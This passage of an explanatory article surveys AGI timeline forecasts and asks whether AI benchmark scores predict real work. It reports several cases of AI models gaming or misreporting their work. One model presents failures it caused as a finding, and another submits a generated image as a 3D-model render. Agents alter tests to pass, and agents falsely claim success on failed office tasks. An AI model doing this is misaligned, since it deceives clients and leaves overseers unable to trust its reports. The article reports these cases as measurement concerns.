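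The forecasts have changed a lot, and have sometimes moved later even as AI progressed. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for the weaker question, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. No system had met the conditions by the end of that month. According to Longterm Wiki, the median was April 2028 by March 2026. It had moved to June 2028 in June, and Metaculus showed September 2027 in the second half of the year. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

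The median for the stronger question was February 2033 in June, according to Metaculus, and November 2030 a few months later, with a middle half from March 2028 to October 2036. The median became more than two years earlier, while the weaker question's shifted by less than ten months.

Metaculus users also expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general system. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But the order makes some sense if users think AI will take longer to build the model car than to surpass people intellectually.

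Both dates forecast when an AI system will meet a list of conditions, not when AI will match human cognition. The weaker list leaves out most of human cognition, including long-term memory, and the stronger list adds a robotics test. A question can also stay open because nobody has run a test, although Metaculus would accept a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the stronger question's conditions.

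### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Brundage chose harder tasks for a bet they made in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If he loses, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If the bet were purely financial, Brundage's side would be worth taking only for someone at least 91% confident of winning. But both men have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so less depends on the result than the odds suggest.

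The judges have not ruled, so the second column of the table gives only an indication of where each task stood in late 2026.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Doubtful, since models still missed events in short videos |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Likely, since GPT-5 could already read long documents well |
| Write *New York Times*-quality obituaries without inventing anything | Plausible with search tools |
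| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong results on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are small and slow |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible with search tools |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents can write very large programs, but not perfectly |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No clear example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No clear example |
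| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Major mathematical proofs, with some human guidance |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Very strong |

Some of the programming evidence comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which reports that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler by February 2026. The agents worked from precise specifications, which is easier than working out what a non-expert wants.

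In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checkable proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This doesn't directly show that a model can translate proofs from any area of mathematics, and the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers. But a system that can write a proof on that scale in checkable form should be able to handle most translations.

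Without the books, screenplays and discoveries, only seven tasks remain, so Brundage can't win unless AI succeeds at one of those three. Discovery looks the most likely, and the judges would then have to decide what counts as "little or no human involvement". Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The bet could therefore depend on wording as much as the Metaculus questions do, although its judges can interpret the wording sensibly. The bet also sets a higher standard than ordinary human ability, since hardly anyone could do one of those three tasks.

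### What experts say when surveyed

The newest large expert survey is the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered the first wave the year before.

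The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then the year in which they expected that agreement, assuming it happened.

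The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Counting the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts' figures give only about a 40% chance by 2050. News reports could easily misstate this as "experts expect AGI in 2050".

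Predicting what a panel will agree on is also different from predicting what AI will do. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how an earlier LEAP report presented a figure as the probability of "rapid" AI progress, when panellists had predicted the percentage of the panel that would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who is sure that AI will progress rapidly could still expect many colleagues to disagree.

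Another question in the 2026 survey avoided most of these problems by using METR's time horizons. The median expert expected a model to achieve 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began. The experts' date therefore implies a doubling about every 18 to 24 months, whereas the horizon had been doubling every four to seven months.

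The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the first result was evidence against one. Their median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

### Definitions and progress in late 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 put the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2027 to the middle of the century. The last prediction in the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October, is simply "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) discusses whether anyone could ever mark that prediction right or wrong, and points out that it includes no definition. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

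Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published the same month, Patel expected it sooner, and a major reason was the speed of AI's advance in mathematics. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

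| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Metaculus | Four tests of "weakly general" AI | September 2027 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median, as of April) |
| Khoja | AGI Score of 95% | End of 2028 (50% chance) |
| Patel | Equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | Four tests of "general" AI | November 2030 (median) |
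| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| LEAP experts | Better than leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050 (median, if it happens by 2100) |

Much of this range comes from differences in definition. The two Metaculus dates are more than three years apart, although many of the same people probably answered both questions. LEAP's definition is much harder to meet than Khoja's, since a well-educated adult would be nowhere near the 90th percentile in every profession. Someone could agree with Khoja about 2028 and with the LEAP experts about 2050 without contradiction.

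Definitions can also create disagreement about whether current systems are AGI, even when everyone uses the same one. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes an argument over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's one-sentence definition of AGI. The policy writer Dean Ball thought it basically did, but Cotra and others disagreed.

Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. Everyone who answered the LEAP question about eight-hour tasks was forecasting the same milestone, but the median answers still differed by nine years. Patel and Erdil also disagree about progress, but less than their dates of 2030 and 2040 suggest, because "full automation" is a more demanding milestone than expert-level ability. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel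 expects AI to match the best experts only a year or so later. They still differ a good deal about how likely AI is to reach that level so soon.

People can also agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores will mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this disagreement as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario who expects AGI much sooner than Erdil does. Further benchmark results won't settle the dispute unless they are clearly connected to performance at work.

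The Automated Coder forecast shows how much judgement can enter even a forecast based on a trend. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons, but they had to decide how long a horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo originally chose tasks that take a person three years, at 80% reliability, then reduced this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, this change brings the forecast date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that the right horizon is unclear and may not exist. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, which is closer to what they want to predict.

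Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that during 2025 most of the well-known forecasters it covers moved their dates later, and that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. They were reacting to the same models and probably to one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

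### How past forecasts of benchmarks turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI for 2030, but forecasts of benchmark scores have a track record. Most of them underestimated progress.

The largest older test of forecasts began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about long-term risks. Thirty-eight of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The surprises included progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests that GPT-5 later scored highly on. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking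 AGI timelines*.

Later panels made similar mistakes. In late 2025, the median forecast of LEAP's experts was that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have helped, but it happened about five years earlier than forecast. In the 2025 survey that asked about memory, LEAP's experts had also given AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. A single unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but this one fits the pattern of experts underestimating progress.

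People who followed AI closely did much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter, predicted what the best scores would be at the end of the year. The table shows the results Epoch AI reported.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
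| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench had reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its trend. The forecasts look a little bolder than they were when compared with the starting scores, because OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath by the time many people answered.

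In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Some predictions from people close to the industry were much too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A model from a different company solved one in November 2026.

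This record is a reason to move the LEAP experts' dates earlier, but it can't show by how much. The experts made their errors in predicting scores on particular tests, while their definition of AGI also depends on cost and on performance in every profession. The 2025 survey is a more direct check on whether people who forecast benchmarks accurately should also be trusted about AGI. Epoch AI compared participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher scores on average, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

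## Whether test scores predict performance on real work

Forecasters who use test scores to predict when AI will reach general intelligence usually assume that a system with high enough scores could also do most jobs. Researchers can check this by giving models real work and seeing whether the results match the scores. So far they match poorly outside a few fields, although models are also improving quickly at real work.

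### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI. The models failed all of them, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the institute extended the experiment in October to more of its regular work.

Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the planning of research projects. According to Epoch AI, each model had about the same context as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders marked the work by hand against the requirements they would set for an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and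 GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%.

Epoch AI published results for newer models in November, and Hong found that none of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported that Fable had just set a record of 174 on that index. October's leaders were also close on the index, and they did equally well at the work. Lee's figures put Fable 5.1 at 164 and Astra at 166. Models with similar index scores therefore performed similarly on the work in one round and very differently in the next. With so few tasks, a couple of unusual results could account for part of the 17 points, but the index scores did not indicate a gap that large.

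A model can meet 82% of the requirements on average and still finish no tasks, because each task has many requirements. If a task had ten and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Scores that measure the share of requirements met are also hard to compare with ordinary benchmark results. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% at Epoch AI and, according to OpenAI, 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0. The 65% is the share of requirements it met, and an employee who met that share would have to redo the work.

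Some of the mistakes were serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

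These look more like failures of judgement and self-monitoring than gaps in knowledge. The ten-domain battery has no separate domain for metacognition, so a model could gain many points on it without getting much better at this kind of work.

The models did succeed at some tasks. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong and colleagues had also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Flawed work can still save time if someone corrects it, but the employer has to keep paying someone who can do the task. This may be one reason AI's economic effects have grown more slowly than its scores.

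The work done at one small research institute is a narrow sample of the economy, and the same models can rank differently on other kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance, which they chose because they expect AI to be most valuable there.

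### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

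An agent receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The highest success rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results published in July 2026: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. News reports that month put Fable at 16.1%, which matches 35 successes out of the 218 projects evaluated before US export controls interrupted the work. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the remaining projects and updated the result.

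A sixfold rise in under a year is very fast, but part of it may come from a better test setup. The newer models could operate more than 30 professional applications and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

Scores can vary widely with the choice of tasks, even among tests based on professional work. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the RLI, but Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that the same model matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations. Someone who saw only the GDPval result would have expected far more automation than anyone could find in the economy.

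The Epoch Capabilities Index does not predict RLI results closely either. Claude Fable 5 had the same index score as GPT-5.5 Pro, an enhanced version of GPT-5.5, but its automation rate was two and a half times GPT-5.5's. Over a longer period, the two measures rise together. An index can therefore be useful for predicting whether next year's models will be better at work, even if it is a poor guide to how much of the work they will be able to do.

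Many RLI projects depend on pictures, video or sound, so the low rates partly reflect the weaknesses in vision and hearing that also appeared in the ten-domain battery. In July, the models still could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, although a skilled person can do both quickly.

### Programmers working with AI

Most people who use AI at work check and direct it, so how well it performs on its own may understate its value. Controlled trials can measure that value directly. In the best-known one, METR (2025) studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is no guide to AI's effect in late 2026.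 But the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, models released about four months apart. Participants all had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

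This is good evidence that improvements between models can benefit their users. But the study was a pilot with a single task, whose success was unusually easy to measure by the script's running time. Every participant used AI, so the 1.8 figure measures the difference between two models rather than the benefit of using AI at all.

Even when AI makes one part of a job much faster, the other parts may also come to take up most of the total time. If programming takes 60% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes 46% as long as before, so it is only about 2.2 times faster. Anthropic's staff already have a version of this problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in their Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings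 than a year ago.

An extra gain in productivity would matter most for forecasts if it came in AI research. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test. The two findings are compatible, since a model can greatly speed up researchers without being able to replace them.

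### Why scores and usefulness come apart

Contamination, the most familiar explanation, doesn't always have a large effect. Epoch AI checked for it with the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly a decade old and which models have learned a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. In the sequel, which came out in 2026, it won 35% at the hardest difficulty. That setting is easier than the original's, and top human players win about 95% of games on it, compared with 85% in the original. Astra still came closer to them in the sequel, which it had learned less about, so memorised strategies can't explain most of its skill.

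Training aimed at a test can raise scores even when the model has never seen the questions. The clearest measured case is the 76-million-parameter model that far outscored o3 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but isn't useful for other work. A leading model trained on a benchmark's style of question has many other abilities, but its score on that benchmark will still overstate them.

Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, and automatic grading can miss what a client would care about. The Center for AI Safety measured this by building an AI judge for the RLI and calibrating it on older models, whose work human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it could be useful for following a trend,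 but it badly overstated how much work the newest ones could do. To judge a 3D model properly, an evaluator has to open it in design software and inspect it, which AI agents still do poorly.

Software has the same problem in a milder form. METR assessed an agent's code for 18 tasks from its 2025 trial, using both automatic tests and manual review. Code that passed the tests often still needed better documentation, more tests or tidying before the project could use it.

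Some of the difficulty of a job is working out what the task is, and benchmark designers usually remove that difficulty. For the RLI, reviewers made sure that each project came with complete instructions and materials, according to Epoch AI. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 simulated clients and 1,789 files, leaves more for the agent to discover. In one case, a client called Anna had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that she would qualify for a tax exemption on either date, but didn't warn her that she would lose the exemption, which covers gains of up to $250,000, if the sale was delayed past August 2027. The agent would have received full credit on a test that marked only the answer to her question. Surge AI has an interest in showing such gaps because it sells data for training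 and testing models, but a competent adviser would have warned her.

Agents can also get a passing score by cheating, for instance by altering the test instead of solving the problem. The security company Gray Swan measured how often this happens in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which has 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. If a model cheats half the time, its score on an unsupervised test could mean very little. But cheating is a poor explanation for Astra's results at Epoch AI, because Astra cheated the least and still did much worse at the work than its index score would suggest.

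The same behaviour can fool a client. For one RLI project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to be a view of the three-dimensional model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and had no textures.

### How small errors add up

A long job gives a model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. If a job has n steps, every step has to succeed, and each has an independent probability p of succeeding, then

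chance of finishing correctly = pⁿ

With 99% success per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising the success rate to 99.9% raises that chance to about 90%. The model's score on a benchmark of single steps would improve by less than one point, although the model had gone from usually failing the job to usually finishing it. Small inconsistencies of the kind that Humanity's First Exam revealed could therefore matter a great deal in long tasks.

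The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but they might not be. For example, models can notice and repair their mistakes. If a model caught half its errors before they did any damage, its effective success rate would be 99.5% per step, and it would finish 61% of the jobs.

Mistakes may also be concentrated in certain jobs. Suppose each job has 100 steps, and a model makes no errors in half of its jobs but gets only 98% of the steps right in the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it would finish all of the first group and 13% of the second, or 57% overall. METR's results for GPT-5 are consistent with this, since on most of the two-hour tasks the model either succeeded every time or failed every time.

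On the other hand, one error can make later ones more likely. A model that writes a wrong figure in its notes will use that figure in its later work, which could make the true chance of success lower than the formula gives.

Whether errors do more harm than the formula predicts depends largely on whether the agent notices them. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that involve several applications, Zapier found that agents wrongly reported success in 72% of the failures by a Claude Opus model, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by a Gemini model. An agent that treats a task as finished has no reason to look for its mistake. Zapier designed the test and makes automation software. These models are no longer the best available, so current rates could be lower.

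The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. This is evidence that accumulated errors aren't the main obstacle in every field, since they should make models fail more often on longer projects. For freelance work, the type of task apparently matters more than the number of steps, so METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, may not carry over to it.

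### Where higher scores did carry over

Programming and mathematics are the main exceptions to the gap between test scores and practical use. Models had improved very quickly on tests in both fields, and in 2026 they produced work that specialists had not expected so soon.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original was about 535,000 lines of Zig, another programming language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the directing, with support from a team. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that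 the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that earlier that month, a company's research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model also built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. People had already proved the theorem, but putting a proof into checkable form was expected to take them years.

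In both fields, a model can easily check whether its work is correct. Lean rejects a proof with a single invalid step, and engineers can compare a rewritten program with the original. Errors are much less likely to accumulate because the model can locate a failure and try again as often as its budget allows. The same checks make trial-and-error training possible, so high test scores and useful work have a common cause in these fields.

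The work also came with most of its context. An old program specifies in detail what the new one must do, and a conjecture states exactly what someone has to prove. By contrast, Epoch AI's tasks required a model to decide which experiment was worth running or which finding a reader would care about, and no program can check those decisions.

People still had important roles. Alpöge guided Claude through much of the proof, and the engineers decided what to rewrite. Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement it was given, so people still have to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI examined and affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics.

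These achievements are strong evidence that benchmark gains can be real, and they rule out memorisation or tricks as the only source of high scores. They are weaker evidence about management, teaching or design, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what good work is. If easy checking is what matters, test scores should predict usefulness best in fields where someone can build a reliable check, and a forecast based on programming and mathematics will give dates that are too early for many other jobs.

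### What poor results at work mean for a battery score

GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten-domain battery but completed only 1.7% of the RLI projects, as a reader noted in a comment on the article by Hong and colleagues. These results are compatible because *A Definition of AGI* measures cognitive abilities one at a time and does not claim to predict how much work AI will automate. A project can need six abilities at once, and a serious weakness in any one of them may be enough to fail it, even if the other five are strong.

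An AI system might have every ability the tests measure and still do poorly at work because it lacks the right software, access to a company's records or permission to act. Poor results at work therefore don't by themselves show that a high score on the tests was wrong.

A system's failure at a job would be harder to dismiss if it had scored close to 100% on the battery and had the same tools and information as a new employee. A well-educated adult would usually learn the job within months. The most likely explanation for the system's failure would be that the battery left out an ability people have, such as judging the quality of one's own work, or that its tests measured the listed abilities poorly. No one has been able to run this comparison, because no published system has come close to 100%.
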